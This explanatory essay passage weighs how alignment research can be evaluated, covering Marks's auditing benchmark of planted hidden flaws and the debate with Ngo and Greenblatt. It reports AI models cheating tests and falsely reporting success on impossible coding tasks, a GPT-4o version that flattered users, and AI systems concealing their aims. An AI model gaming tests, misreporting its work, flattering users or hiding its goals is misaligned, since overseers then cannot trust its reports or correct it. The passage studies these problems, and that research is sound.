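They cite the behaviour of existing models as a warning. When a coding task was impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts. These errors were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows this in open research.

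Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether", but abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous AI.

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that even a routine experiment involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. The two views are partly compatible. The plan requires people to check that an experiment was sound and to tell what it implies about a much more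 capable system, and they may be able to do only the first.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on problems with known answers. Researchers could give AI systems problems that humans solved after the AI's training data ended, or have non-experts supervise work that experts can grade. They would learn which methods catch errors, but not whether those methods also work on problems that no expert can grade.

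### Can audits provide a reliable score?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks that one part of alignment research can have a measurable true outcome. In an alignment audit, investigators search an AI for hidden goals or harmful tendencies. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes scoring the investigators' tools as follows:

1. Researchers train an AI to have a hidden flaw, so they know the right answer.
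2. An auditing agent, which is another AI, tries to find the flaw without being told what it is.
3. Researchers repeat the audit many times, with and without a new tool.
4. If the agent succeeds more often with the tool, the tool counts as progress.

Marks compares this with other areas of AI research, where everyone agrees on what to improve, such as speed. He argues that without an agreed measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people decide which ideas are promising. In his team's first tests, tools for searching the AI's training data and reading its internal activity seemed to help most.

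Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected strongly in the comments, arguing that bad metrics are worse than none. He said that major scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that nobody can specify in advance which problems those concepts will solve. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have chosen the wrong one and missed most of what followed. Ngo wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that they will instead optimise proxies that someone else designed.

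Marks agreed with that last point but replied that Ngo had given no specific reason to think this metric is bad. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show an insight is real, as physicists did with the atomic bomb. Marks has the better argument about this metric, since a tool that can't find a flaw its makers planted has failed a relevant test. Ngo's warning applies more to a field that pursues the score for its own sake.

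Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting, raised the more direct problem that the planted flaws may be unlike the ones that matter, partly because current AI systems are poor at hiding their aims. The score would then be a proxy validated on one class of flaws and applied to another. Marks shares this concern. When he wrote in August 2025, his team had only one high-quality test of this kind for open-ended audits. Building it had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, and the AI it used was stranger than any a company would release.

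He therefore suggests also testing auditors on flaws that arose by accident in released products, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Those flaws are real, but such a test includes only the ones that people noticed while using the products, much as New York's bail records covered only the defendants whom judges released. An auditing agent could find all of them and still miss flaws that an AI successfully conceals.
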